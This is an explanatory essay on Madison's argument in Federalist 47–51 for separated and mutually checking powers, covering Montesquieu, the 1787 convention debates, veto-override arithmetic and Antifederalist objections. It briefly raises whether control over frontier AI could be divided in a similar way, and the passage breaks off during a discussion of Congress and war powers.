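# Madison's separation of powers: rival powers inside one constitution, and whether authority over AI could be divided the same way

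## Balance, rules and the problem Madison set out to solve

The separation of powers divides government's functions among offices that different people hold. One office makes the laws, another carries them out, and a third judges cases. The best-known American argument for it is in five newspaper essays, numbers 47 to 51 of *The Federalist*, which James Madison published in New York in January and February 1788. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote the series under the shared name Publius. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023) describes the essays as first of all political documents, meant to convince New Yorkers that they had to ratify the new Constitution. Hamilton also claimed to have written No. 50 and No. 51. The Founders Online edition of *The Federalist No. 51* judges Madison's claim to that essay the stronger, partly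 because many of its sentences closely match his earlier writings.

Madison stated the problem in *Federalist 51*: the framers of a government must give it enough power to keep order among the people, and must then "oblige it to control itself". A government that can stop robbers, collect taxes and raise an army can also rob and imprison the people it protects. Weakening it is a poor remedy, because a weak government can't protect people from their stronger neighbours.

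People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its weights are the numbers in the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Deployment means putting a model to use inside a company, in government or with the public. A company or state with enough control over frontier models, weights, compute and deployment to restrain dangerous uses could also use them against everyone else.

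### Non-domination, and two ways to secure it

Political theorists call the kind of freedom at stake non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power goes unused. The standard illustration is slavery, which Montesquieu defined in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) as a right that makes one man the absolute master of another's life and fortune. A slave with a kind master may go for years without a blow or even a harsh order, yet he has to study his master's moods, because the kindness can end whenever the master likes. He would be free if freedom meant only the absence of interference, but on the non-domination view he is not, and neither are the subjects of a mild king whom nobody can stop. Montesquieu came close to this view when he described political liberty as a tranquillity of mind that rests on each person's belief in his own safety,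 under a government where "one man need not be afraid of another".

So a decent ruler does not solve the problem, and the remedy has to change what the ruler can do. One remedy is countervailing power, the ability of one power holder to resist or block another. It works even on people who care nothing for the law. A king who cannot raise money without his nobles has to bargain with them, whatever he thinks of their rights.

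Rivalry alone protects very little, however. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu describes the Molossi, an ancient people who did not know how to limit their king's power and so created two kings. This weakened the state more than the crown: "they wanted rivals, and they created enemies." Sparta could tolerate two kings, he adds, because they were only part of its constitution. *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy* (2020), by the political theorist Jacob Levy, gives the example of Nazi Germany, where the SS, the Gestapo and the army had different agendas, competed for power and tried to limit one another's successes. None of this made anyone safer under the law. Rivals resist each other where their own interests conflict, but nothing obliges them to protect a third party, and they may gain more by sharing what they can take. For similar reasons,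 the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that reciprocal power cannot secure freedom without constitutional provision.

The other remedy is constitutional constraint, a limit on power set by a standing rule that power holders cannot change alone. A rule can protect people who have no strength of their own, and it lets everyone know in advance what counts as an abuse. But somebody has to act when an official breaks the rule, and anybody strong enough to coerce a government poses the same danger. A written limit that nobody has both the strength and the motive to enforce is what Madison called a parchment barrier.

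### Social classes and separate functions

Madison inherited two bodies of thought about how to divide power. The older is the theory of mixed government, which sorts governments by who rules (one person, a few, or the many) and recommends a blend. Aristotle suggested that such a blend might be the best form people could realistically attain. Polybius, in *The Histories*, thought the Romans had attained it. He wrote that Rome looked like a despotism if one considered only the consuls, an aristocracy if one considered only the senate, and a democracy if one considered only the powers of the people, and that not even a native could say which it was. Each part could obstruct the others. Polybius explains that a consul leading an army seemed to have absolute authority but depended on both the senate and the people.

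Writers later applied the same scheme to England's king, lords and commons. Levy warns against reading separation into it: "To mix is not to separate." Medieval kings brought nobles and then towns into government to get their money and cooperation, and the three orders pooled their authority. The English phrase "the Crown in Parliament" still refers to that pooled power. The social orders did give their members a motive to defend their institutions. A lord defended the privileges of the House of Lords because they were his own and his son would inherit them. But mixed government did not stop the same body from making a law and then trying a man under it.

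Montesquieu's Book XI is about this kind of separation. In chapter 4, he observes that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" and concludes that power must check power. In chapter 6, on the constitution of England, he divides the work of government into making laws, carrying out public resolutions and trying individuals' cases. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, shows that much of this came from John Locke and English writers of Montesquieu's own day, and that Montesquieu used the word "executive" in two other senses before settling on the modern one. Montesquieu's main innovation was to treat judging as equal to the other two functions.

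Montesquieu then describes the danger of letting the same hands hold two of the functions. A monarch or senate that both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who is also the legislator can decide a case by whatever rule he pleases, which exposes the subject's life to arbitrary control, and one who is also the executive has the force to act as an oppressor. Levy ties the argument to the old common-law maxim that nobody may be judge in his own cause, under which the Crown cannot decide a prosecution it brings.

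Separate offices are still not enough. Venice had one council to legislate, another to govern and a third to judge, but the magistrates of all three came from the same body of nobles, which in Montesquieu's view made them "almost one and the same power". In England as he described it, different people hold the powers, and each power can restrain the others. The two houses of the legislature can reject each other's measures. The king can reject a law, though he cannot enact or amend one. The legislature can examine how ministers have executed its laws and can punish the ministers, though it cannot try the king. Later writers call such arrangements checks and balances, meaning that each office has a partial share in the others' work, which lets it block or delay them. Montesquieu admitted that powers arranged this way ought to come to a state of "repose or inaction". He replied only that human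 affairs have to move, so the three would be forced to move together. This hardly answers the problem of deadlock, which Vile observes that Montesquieu dismissed.

The Americans faced a bigger difficulty because they had no king and no nobles. Montesquieu's offices rested on real social orders, and he wanted the nobility to be hereditary so that it would have a considerable interest in defending privileges that the people envied. As Levy reads him, his checks worked because men with a sense of their own rank would refuse orders from a king. Under the Constitution of 1787, every office was to draw its authority, directly or indirectly, from the same people, which brought it uncomfortably close to the case of Venice. Officeholders would need a reason other than rank to resist one another.

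### Federalist 47: what separation forbids

The Antifederalists, who opposed the Constitution, raised a simpler objection. The plan gave the president a veto over legislation and had the Senate try impeachments, which they said violated the maxim that the three departments must be separate and distinct. In *The Federalist 47* (1788) Madison fully accepts their premise. He calls the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands belong to one person or many, and whether or not the people elected them.

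Madison then argues that they misread the maxim. Montesquieu took it from Britain, where the king forms part of the legislature, makes treaties with the force of law, and appoints the judges. One house of Parliament tries impeachments and hears final appeals. Montesquieu knew this and still called the country free, so he cannot have meant that departments should have no "partial agency" in each other's acts. He must have meant that nobody who exercises the whole power of one department may exercise the whole power of another. The king passes this test because he can veto any law but cannot make one by himself, and he appoints judges but cannot sit as one.

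Madison's other proof comes from the American states. He goes through eleven state constitutions and finds none that kept the departments wholly apart, including those that stated the principle in absolute terms. Virginia's constitution said that no department should exercise powers belonging to another, but it let the legislature choose the governor, the governor's council and all the principal executive and judicial officers. In New Jersey the legislature appointed the governor, who presided over one of its houses and sat on the highest court of appeal.

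Madison's reading of Montesquieu works as a reply to the Antifederalists, but it is generous to his own side. Vile agrees that Montesquieu combined separation with mutual checks, but finds it equally clear that he wanted each agency to keep mainly to its own function, which is a stricter requirement than Madison attributes to him. Madison's test is also weak, since a constitution fails it only when two *whole* powers are united, and a department could lose nearly all its power before that happened. Madison seems to have seen this problem. He declines to recommend the state constitutions as models, and remarks that none of them made competent provision for "maintaining in practice the separation delineated on paper".

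### Federalist 48: written boundaries in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Madison takes up that remark in *The Federalist 48*, where he also tightens the standard by saying that no department should directly and completely administer another's powers, or have an "overruling influence" over how the other uses them. He then turns to how to stop encroachment, which is one office taking over powers that the constitution gives to another. Most of the states had relied on drawing the boundaries precisely, which Madison argues had failed. He thinks separation will not last unless each department has some constitutional control over the others. On his account, the only way to uphold the maxim was therefore the blending of powers that critics believed violated it.

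Madison expected encroachment to come from legislatures. People rightly watch a hereditary king who holds large powers. But in a republic with a limited executive, popular support gives the assembly confidence, and it is large enough to feel the passions of a crowd yet small enough to plan. Its powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure. It also controls taxation and strongly influences what officials in the other departments are paid.

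For Virginia, Madison relies on Thomas Jefferson, its former governor. Jefferson wrote that all the powers of government had in effect ended up with the legislature, and that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". The state's constitution forbade anyone to exercise more than one kind of power at a time. But judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also depended on it to stay in office, so they were unlikely to resist it. If they did, the legislature could pass whatever it wanted as a statute that bound them. It had accordingly decided cases that belonged to the courts, and it was getting into the habit of directing the executive during its sessions.

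Pennsylvania had gone further and created a Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to investigate whether anyone had violated the state constitution. The council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, as the constitution required. It also found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, usurped executive powers, changed judges' salaries that were supposed to stay fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

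Two states are a small sample, and Madison picked them. He admits that the war with Britain explains some of the Pennsylvania breaches, though he thinks most had no such excuse. He is less convincing about the breaches by Pennsylvania's executive. He attributes them to the war, the wishes of the legislature, and the fact that the executive was a council large enough to behave like an assembly, so he ends up counting even the executive's offences against legislatures. Later events have not supported that emphasis. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes that vast amounts of power have moved from the legislature to the presidency over the last century. Madison's argument about parchment still holds despite this mistake, because it does not depend on which department is stronger. Virginia had a clear rule, but the legislature that broke it controlled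 the salaries of the people the rule protected.

### Federalist 49 and 50: why not ask the people?

If the branches cannot police their own boundaries, the public is the obvious judge, but in *The Federalist 49* Madison thinks regular appeals to the public would fail to keep the branches in their places. He is responding to Jefferson's proposal that whenever two of the three branches agreed, each by a two-thirds vote, a convention should meet to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison treats the idea with respect. He accepts that the people are the only legitimate source of power, and that no branch has a better right than another to settle where its own powers end. He therefore wants a way to appeal to the people kept open for "great and extraordinary occasions".

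The plan does nothing when two branches combine against the third, and an offending legislature could block a convention by winning over about a third of the members of either of the others. Madison does not press this, since better drafting might fix it. He puts more weight on the objection that repeated appeals would weaken public respect for the constitution. Each would imply a defect in the government, and governments rest on opinion. People hold an opinion more firmly when many others share it and have long done so. "A nation of philosophers" could do without such support, but no government should expect to rule one. Frequent appeals would also stir up public passions. Americans had written their constitutions in the middle of a war, when danger and trust in their leaders kept ordinary quarrels down, and Madison did not expect those conditions again.

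The objection Madison calls the greatest is that legislators would usually win these appeals. Legislatures do most of the encroaching, so the appeals would usually come from the executive and the judges, who are few and whom most voters know slightly or not at all. Legislators are numerous, live among the voters and have relatives and friends everywhere. The influence that won them their seats in the legislature would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. A popular executive or a flagrant usurpation might sometimes make the contest more equal, but the public would still divide along party lines and around well-known leaders, and would decide by passion rather than reason.

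In *The Federalist 50*, Madison argues that holding the reviews at fixed dates does not help much. If they come soon after the events, the same passions are still at work. If they come late, the threat of censure in ten or twenty years is too weak to stop an assembly of one or two hundred members set on a favourite goal. By then the abuse will have done its damage or become entrenched.

Madison returns here to the Council of Censors, this time as a failed remedy. Fourteen of its members had sat in the assembly they were supposed to judge, and others had served in the executive. The council split into two fixed parties, and Madison found the same names opposed on every question, even unrelated ones. He says people who reason freely about many separate questions won't always divide the same way, so the fixed split must come from passion. He knew of no case in which the council's decisions,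 right or wrong, changed what the legislature did, and in one instance the legislature rejected the council's reading of the constitution and prevailed. Barring former officials from such a body would only fill it with less able members of the same parties.

Using the council both ways is somewhat awkward. If passion governed it, its findings are doubtful evidence for No. 48. Madison's defense is his remark in that earlier essay that both sides in the council had accepted most of the facts as true. He also concedes that a single experiment, in somewhat peculiar circumstances, may not be conclusive.

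### The question that opens No. 51

By the end of No. 50, Madison has rejected both precise written boundaries and outside judges, whether convened as needed or at fixed intervals. *Federalist 51* therefore opens by asking how to maintain in practice the partition of power that the constitution lays down. Madison answers that, since "all these exterior provisions" have proved inadequate, the framers must arrange the interior of the government so that the relations among its parts keep each in its proper place.

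This answer combines the two remedies by using rules to create rivals who then enforce those rules. A constitution can set up separate offices, fill them in different ways and give each some means of obstructing the others, so that law creates the rivalry that rank created in Montesquieu's England. The people in those offices then have something of their own to lose when another branch encroaches, and the legal means to resist. Only the Constitution's veto clause lets a president refuse a bill that strips the presidency of its powers, and in such a case the limits on Congress hold only if the president is willing to use the veto.

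## How Federalist 51 divides and arms the offices of government

*The Federalist 51* is short for an essay that later readers have relied on so heavily. Madison declines to develop his idea in full and offers "a few general observations", but they make up a fairly complete design. Each office gets its own source of authority, some legal means of resisting the others, and holders with a personal reason to use them. Madison then corrects for some offices being stronger than others. At the end he adds two safeguards from outside the three branches, the states and the variety of interests in a large country.

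### A will of its own

Madison first argues that each department needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this principle would require the people to choose legislators, presidents and judges through entirely separate channels. The Constitution comes fairly close for the two political branches. Under Article I, voters choose the House of Representatives. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to voters. Under Article II, electors from each state choose the president. Article I also bars anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress, so a president cannot give members executive jobs while they keep their seats.

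The convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787 nearly left this part out. For most of the summer, its plan had Congress elect the president. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania warned in August, "The legislature will contrive to soften down the President," according to Madison's notes in *Records of the Federal Convention*. A president elected this way would have had the right to veto bills, but he would have owed his job to the legislators who passed them.

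Judges are the exception, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Madison gives two reasons for allowing this. Judging takes special qualifications, so judges should be chosen by the method that best finds them. Judges also hold their places permanently, which "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. Article III provides this permanence by letting judges serve during good behaviour, in practice for life. Without that protection, a judge who needed reappointment in four years would have reason to please the president and the senators. Madison does not consider that a president can get much the same result by picking a judge who already agrees with him.

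Control over pay matters as much as control over appointments. If the legislature controlled the pay of presidents and judges, Madison writes, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". Hamilton explains in *The Federalist 73* (1788) that a legislature could force a president to obey by cutting his pay or tempt him to obey by raising it, since "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". Article II therefore forbids Congress to raise or cut a president's salary during his term, and forbids him to take any other payment from the United States or a state. Article III forbids cuts to judges' pay but allows raises, which makes sense because judges may serve for decades while prices rise.

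The salary clause also guards against a president who might sell his consent to bills. Benjamin Franklin told the convention that under Pennsylvania's old proprietary government, no good law could pass without a private bargain with the governor, who wanted a higher salary or a gift each time. Eventually the assembly sent him payment orders with the bills so that he could collect the money before signing. During attacks on the western settlements, the governor refused to approve measures for their defence until the assembly agreed not to tax his estate. James Wilson, also of Pennsylvania, replied that the governor's case was different, partly because the Constitution would fix the president's salary.

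### Means and motive

Other departments can easily overrun an official who is independent but can only protest. Madison writes that the "great security" against the gradual concentration of power is giving each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. He adds that the means must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", so a department that faces a stronger opponent needs stronger defences.

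Most of these means give one department a share in another's work. The president can veto bills. Congress controls spending, because Article I requires an appropriation made by law before money can leave the Treasury. Without that clause, a president could pay for an army or an agency that Congress opposed, and George Mason of Virginia told the convention that the purse and the sword should never "get into the same hands". The Senate can refuse the president's nominees. If it could not, he could fill the courts and departments with people who owed their posts to him alone.

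Congress can also impeach. The House accuses an official by simple majority, and the Senate removes him if two thirds of the members present vote to convict. A president has a fixed term and a protected salary, so without impeachment Congress could not remove him before the next election if he abused the office. Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 66* (1788), defends splitting these roles between the houses, arguing that it keeps the same people from being both accusers and judges.

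Madison wanted officeholders to have a personal motive to defend their offices. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, and the interest of the person must be "connected with the constitutional rights of the place". A senator who enjoys power has a reason to keep the Senate powerful, so he will resist a grasping president even if he cares little about liberty. The design assumes that people are not angels, since "If men were angels, no government would be necessary". Madison thought the method was ordinary good sense, as governments already arranged minor offices so that each could check another and private interest would help protect public rights.

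Separate elections, fixed terms and the ban on holding two offices together create the motive by tying an official's career to one institution, at least for a while. If the tie is weak, officials leave their legal powers of defense unused. Morris had raised this doubt in July 1787. He argued that a British king had too great an interest in his powers ever to give any up, but he feared that an American executive would not resist because his interest was "so inconsiderable & so transitory". Party loyalty has since made the doubt more serious, because it can attach an official to colleagues in another branch.

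### Splitting the strong branch and arming the weak one

Madison thinks the departments cannot all have equal powers of self-defence, because in a republic "the legislative authority, necessarily, predominates". He therefore wants to divide the legislature into two houses that differ in how they are elected and in their "principles of action", with as little connection as their common work allows. Article I gives representatives two-year terms and senators six-year terms, and it requires both houses to pass a bill. An encroachment that appeals to one house can then fail in the other, a check that Pennsylvania lacked because its encroaching assembly had only one house.

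Madison wants to strengthen the weak executive, but he calls an absolute veto, the seemingly natural weapon, neither altogether safe nor sufficient by itself. A president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The convention had already rejected such a veto on 4 June 1787, when all ten state delegations present voted against Wilson and Hamilton's motion to give the executive a veto that Congress could not override. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected to letting one man stop the will of the whole. Gunning Bedford of Delaware opposed every outside check on the legislature and would have relied entirely on a parchment barrier, the boundaries marked in the Constitution.

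Madison opposed the absolute veto because he thought a veto with a well-chosen override rule would serve the same purpose. He told the delegates that an American executive would rarely have the firmness to resist Congress unless part of Congress backed him. Hamilton later developed the point in *Federalist 73*. A veto that Congress could override might be more useful than an absolute one, because a president afraid to block a law alone might readily send it back for another vote, knowing that if his objection succeeded, a respectable number of legislators would share the blame.

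No. 51 suggests strengthening the president further through "some qualified connection" with the weaker house of the legislature. Madison does not specify the connection, but the Constitution provides several. The Senate shares the president's power over appointments and treaties, and senators can sustain a veto. These shared powers give senators a reason to protect the presidency without separating them entirely from Congress.

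Madison had wanted to go further and join the president with judges in a Council of Revision. The convention's first plan included this council, in which the executive and some national judges would examine every bill together. New York already had one. An editors' note to Madison's No. 47 explains that the state's governor, chancellor and supreme court judges had ten days to reject a bill or propose changes, and that two thirds of each house could override them. Madison argued that an elected executive would need both support and supervision, because he would lack a king's wealth and standing and disappointed rivals would attack him. Judges could provide both, Madison thought, and would gain a defence for themselves. Wilson added that a law could be unjust, unwise or dangerous and still not be unconstitutional enough for judges to refuse to apply it.

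The delegates voted the council down by eight states to three on 6 June, and by four to three, with two divided, on 21 July. On 15 August they rejected a new version, again by eight to three. It would have let two thirds of each house override an objection from either the president or the judges, but required three quarters if both objected. Many opponents thought judges would be biased towards laws they had helped to shape. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts made a sharper point: the judges would outnumber the executive on the council, and so could use his own veto to "sacrifice him". Wilson fairly answered that a voting rule could prevent this, but nobody had written one.

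Judges thus had no share in lawmaking, and No. 51 gives them no defense beyond secure tenure and pay. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts had argued that they needed none, because they could decide whether laws were constitutional when cases came before them. In a letter to James Monroe quoted in The Constitutionalist's *July 21* (2021), Madison later wrote that a judicial veto restricted to constitutional points would have "precluded the question" of judges annulling laws. Congress could have overridden that veto with a large enough majority, so it would have had the final say on such points.

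### What the veto protects and what it entrenches

Under Article I, section 7, a president who objects to a bill returns it to the house where it began. It then becomes law only if two thirds of each house vote for it, which means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if every member votes. The veto therefore stands if 146 representatives or 34 senators support it. More than a third of either house is enough, although Hamilton writes as though the president needed that share of both.

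Suppose Congress passes a bill that takes control of federal prosecutions from the executive and gives it to a House committee. The vote is 250 to 185 in the House and 55 to 45 in the Senate. If the president vetoes the bill, its supporters can override the veto only by winning over 40 representatives and 12 senators who voted against it. The veto therefore lets the president protect the powers of the office even when majorities in both houses vote to reduce them.

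The delegates raised the vote needed to override a veto from two thirds to three quarters in August, then lowered it again on 12 September, by six states to four with one divided. Morris calculated that in the small Congress they were planning, the change made a difference of two votes in one house and at most five in the other. At today's sizes, the difference would be 8 senators and 37 representatives. Gerry and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina feared that a three-quarters requirement would let a few senators combine with the president to block proper laws, and Gerry thought hopes of office would tempt them. Madison pointed out that since August the plan had changed from a president elected by Congress for seven years to one chosen by the people for four. He still preferred three quarters, because the checks in the state constitutions had proved too weak.

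Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto too little rather than too much. Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* counts 2,596 vetoes up to December 2024, of which Congress overrode 112, or about 4 percent. The count includes pocket vetoes, in which a bill dies unsigned after Congress adjourns. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019) explains that Congress has no chance to override those, so including them makes the veto look stronger than it is. The figures also miss some of the veto's influence because they leave out every bill that Congress dropped or softened because a veto was likely, an effect that Wilson called the veto's "silent operation".

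Even a broad majority can fail to override a veto. President Trump issued two vetoes in December 2025, and Congress overrode neither. On one, of a bill for a water project in Colorado, 35 House Republicans joined all 213 Democrats in voting to override, according to The Conclave's *Dozens of House Republicans defy Trump, join Democrats in failed veto override*. Their 248 votes were a clear majority but less than the required two thirds.

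The two-thirds vote needed to override a veto also helps a president keep powers that Congress has delegated to him. If every member votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a law giving the president a new power, which he will usually want to sign. Senate debate rules often raise the 51 to 60. If he vetoes a law taking the power back, overriding him requires 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep a delegated power even if the other 66 senators and the entire House want it returned.

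Justice Neil Gorsuch made this argument in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the president's claim that an emergency-powers law let him impose tariffs. Gorsuch warned that once the Court reads a doubtful law as granting a power, the power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The case concerned how to read one statute, but the problem starts with how Congress writes its statutes. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, compares several ways to delegate power. Congress used to reserve the right to cancel executive decisions by a simple majority, sometimes of only one house, until the Court struck down such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The National Emergencies Act lets Congress end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president who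 declared the emergency can veto the resolution. A power with an expiry date avoids this difficulty. For example, the Trade Act of 1974 allows a temporary import surcharge for up to 150 days, after which it ends without any action by Congress.

*Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) argues that Gorsuch exaggerates. It cites the National Emergencies Act, which passed the House by 388 to 5 and ended four standing emergencies after President Ford signed it in 1976. It also cites the defence act for 2026, which repealed two old authorisations for war in Iraq by 312 to 112 and 77 to 20. These cases show that Congress can recover power when large majorities agree, which the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto already allows. Appropriations are better evidence for the paper's view. To keep funding from lapsing, President Obama signed a spending bill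 that restricted transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. Money runs out unless Congress renews it, so delay favours Congress, and a veto cannot produce funds.

Bare majorities have been less successful. In 2019 Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency that Trump was using to build a border wall, but he vetoed it and Congress did not override him. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208 to curb his powers in the war with Iran, as ABC News' *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war* (2026) reported. The Senate agreed by 50 to 48. The measure was only symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A binding measure would have had to survive a veto. By September even that majority had gone, and the Senate rejected another resolution by 50 to 49, as The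 National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reported.

Madison saw the veto as a defence against a legislature that would strip the executive of its powers. When Congress gives powers to the president, however, he can also use the veto to stop Congress from taking them back. The impeachment rule makes the transfer even harder to reverse, since the 34 senators who can sustain a veto can also prevent a conviction.

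### The states and the many interests

Madison then turns to the federal system. In a single republic, the people give all their power to one government, which can only be divided internally. Americans first divide power between the national government and the states, then divide each share among separate departments. Madison concludes, "Hence a double security arises to the rights of the people." Article I puts the first division into effect by listing the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people. Without states, a group that captured the national government would control every tax collector and police force in the country.

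Others at the convention had seen the states as a safeguard. John Dickinson of Delaware, in Madison's notes, called their existence an "accidental lucky division" and regretted that some delegates seemed to want to abolish it. In No. 51, Madison writes that the two levels of government will control each other, but he does not list the powers a state could use to do this, as he does for a president, or explain when state officials would want to use them.

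Separate governments do not stop a majority of citizens from using all of them against a minority. Madison had addressed that danger in No. 10 (*Federalist Paper 10 and 51*), where he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole. Voters can usually defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can win elections.

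Federalist 51 considers two ways to protect a minority from an unjust majority. One is to set up a power that does not depend on society, such as a hereditary king. Madison thinks this precarious, because the king may side with the majority or turn against everyone. The other is to have so many groups in society that such a majority is hard to assemble. He compares this to religious freedom, which is safer where there are many sects and none can dominate. He expects that if Rhode Island were separated from the Union, its majorities would oppress people so often that the factions themselves would soon call for a ruler independent of the people.

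This variety of interests comes from the size of the Union, not from any clause of the Constitution, but the other parts of the design depend on it. All the offices draw their authority from the same people, so if one united majority filled them all, the separate methods of appointment would still produce officeholders with the same will, as in Montesquieu's Venice. Madison's argument also offers little protection to people whom every coalition is willing to leave out. Nearly a fifth of the population in the 1790 census were enslaved and had no votes to offer any coalition.

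### The objection that mixing powers breaches separation

Critics of the Constitution disliked the sharing of powers and objected most to the Senate, which would help make laws, approve appointments and treaties, and try impeachments. Cincinnatus, in *Cincinnatus IV*, accused the Constitution's defenders of concealing that one body held legislative, executive and judicial powers. The first Senate would also be small, with at most 26 members and a quorum of 14, and the Center for the Study of the American Constitution notes that such numbers raised fears of bribery. The Federal Farmer, in *An Additional Number of Letters to the Republican* (1788), predicted that senators would "order and dictate" to the president when they were supposed to advise him.

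The most careful version came two months after No. 51, in *Brutus XVI* (1788), which calls the Senate's powers a "strange mixture". Brutus concedes that perfect separation is impossible, that a well-balanced government may need to give the executive a limited part in legislation, and that some body answerable to the people must be able to try high officials. But he still wants as much separation as is practicable, and he can scarcely imagine anyone arguing that all these powers had to be placed in the Senate. He particularly objects to giving a branch of the legislature power over appointments.

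In No. 47, Madison answered that the separation maxim forbids only the union of whole powers. He had given the convention a better answer the previous July, when he defended the Council of Revision. He said that limits on paper were not enough, so the framers had to "add a defensive power to each" department. In his view, this built barriers between the departments rather than blending them. Morris compared the departments to three neighbours who own separate farms, arguing that giving each a right to defend his land against the others does not merge the farms.

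This works well for the veto, which lets a president stop a law but not write one. It is less convincing for appointments. When the Senate confirms a judge or a department head, it helps decide who will serve in another branch, and No. 51 begins by saying that the branches should have as little influence as possible over each other's appointments. Madison accepts "some deviations" from this principle but explains only the one for judges. Brutus's concessions also reduce the dispute to a question of degree, which the test of whole powers cannot settle. The Federal Farmer misjudged the outcome, since the Senate never came to dictate to presidents.

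In *Centinel 1* (1787), Samuel Bryan, a Pennsylvanian who wrote as Centinel, attacked the whole idea of setting officials against one another. He doubted that anyone could create three equal orders with interests so distinct that two would never combine against the third. Differences in talent and industry, he argued, would upset the balance within a day, and each gain would make the next one easier. Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* notes that he wrote four months before No. 51 and had John Adams in mind. His argument about equal orders is weaker against Madison, who assumes that the branches are unequal and tries to correct for it.

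Bryan's other argument is that sharing power obscures blame. Most people do not follow government closely, so if several bodies share each decision, some voters will blame the Senate and others the House. He preferred Pennsylvania's system, with a single legislative assembly, short terms and compulsory rotation, because voters who felt a grievance "cannot mistake the authors". Pennsylvania was an awkward model, as Bryan, a former clerk to its Council of Censors, had reason to know. But No. 51 does not answer this objection. Madison himself calls dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government, and shared powers make that control harder to use.

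### Four conditions for a working check

The states and the variety of interests are part of the setting an office works in. The rest of the design reduces to four conditions for any office meant to check another, in government or elsewhere.

- Independence: who chooses the officeholder, pays him and can dismiss him? The check is weak if the office he is supposed to resist can do any of these things while he is resisting it.
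- Means: what can he lawfully block, delay or refuse without that office's permission? A right to be consulted is not enough.
- Motive: what does he personally lose if another office takes over his powers? If he loses nothing, or gains by giving way, he will probably leave his weapons unused.
- Proportion: are his defences strong enough against the most dangerous rival, without letting him hold on to powers that others have lent him? The answer can change when power moves from one office to another.

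## Why officeholders defend their office, and why party loyalty weakens the motive

A constitution can protect an official's tenure, give him a veto and set the majority needed to override it, but cannot make him want to use the veto. Madison wrote in Federalist 51 that "the interest of the man must be connected with the constitutional rights of the ...", and the rest of the essay depends on this connection.

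### What a legislator would have to gain

Suppose a president refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated for a programme, and a member of the House has to decide whether to fight him. Madison would expect her to fight, because the president has taken power from the House and she belongs to it. But fighting is in her interest only if she expects to stay in the House long enough to use the power she saves, and if her seat is safe from him. A member who hopes to join the cabinet next year gains more by pleasing the president. And because American parties choose their candidates in primary elections, a president who is popular with her party's voters can end her career by backing a challenger, even though he has no legal power to remove her.

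Voters will reward her only if they care who makes a decision as well as what it is. Most people who disliked the programme will be glad it lost its money, and few of them will mind that the president had no right to cancel it. Her prestige also has to depend on the power of the House. That is plausible for a committee chair whose hearings worry cabinet secretaries, but less so for a new member known mainly as the president's ally.

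Even then, she gets only a small share of what she wins. The House's control over spending benefits all 435 members, including those who kept quiet, while she alone faces the president's anger. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Presidents don't have it, because one person holds the whole office and gains from everything added to it. Madison's connection therefore works much better for the presidency than for Congress. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* argues that it isn't odd for President Biden to think differently from Senator Biden, since he had moved to an office with different obligations, but accepts that the design works less clearly in Congress.

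In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), the law professor Daryl Levinson criticized the tendency of judges and scholars to assume that each branch always wants more power or a bigger budget. Elected politicians, he argued, mostly want to keep their seats and get the policies that they and their supporters prefer, and they seldom need a stronger Congress for either. A representative who wants cleaner rivers can write pollution limits into a statute or tell an agency to set them, and the rivers may end up equally clean. If she leaves the job to the agency, she can also blame it when a factory in her district closes. On Levinson's account, officials sometimes take power and sometimes surrender it, depending on what their voters will reward, so nobody can count on them to defend their branch's boundaries.

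Congress's record on war fits this argument well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, both houses almost unanimously authorised the president to use force against whoever he determined was responsible. Congress had passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 to recover its authority after Vietnam, but Kriner (2009), in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, argues that even this law in effect delegated power to the president. It implicitly accepted that a president could send troops abroad for up to ninety days without Congress's approval.

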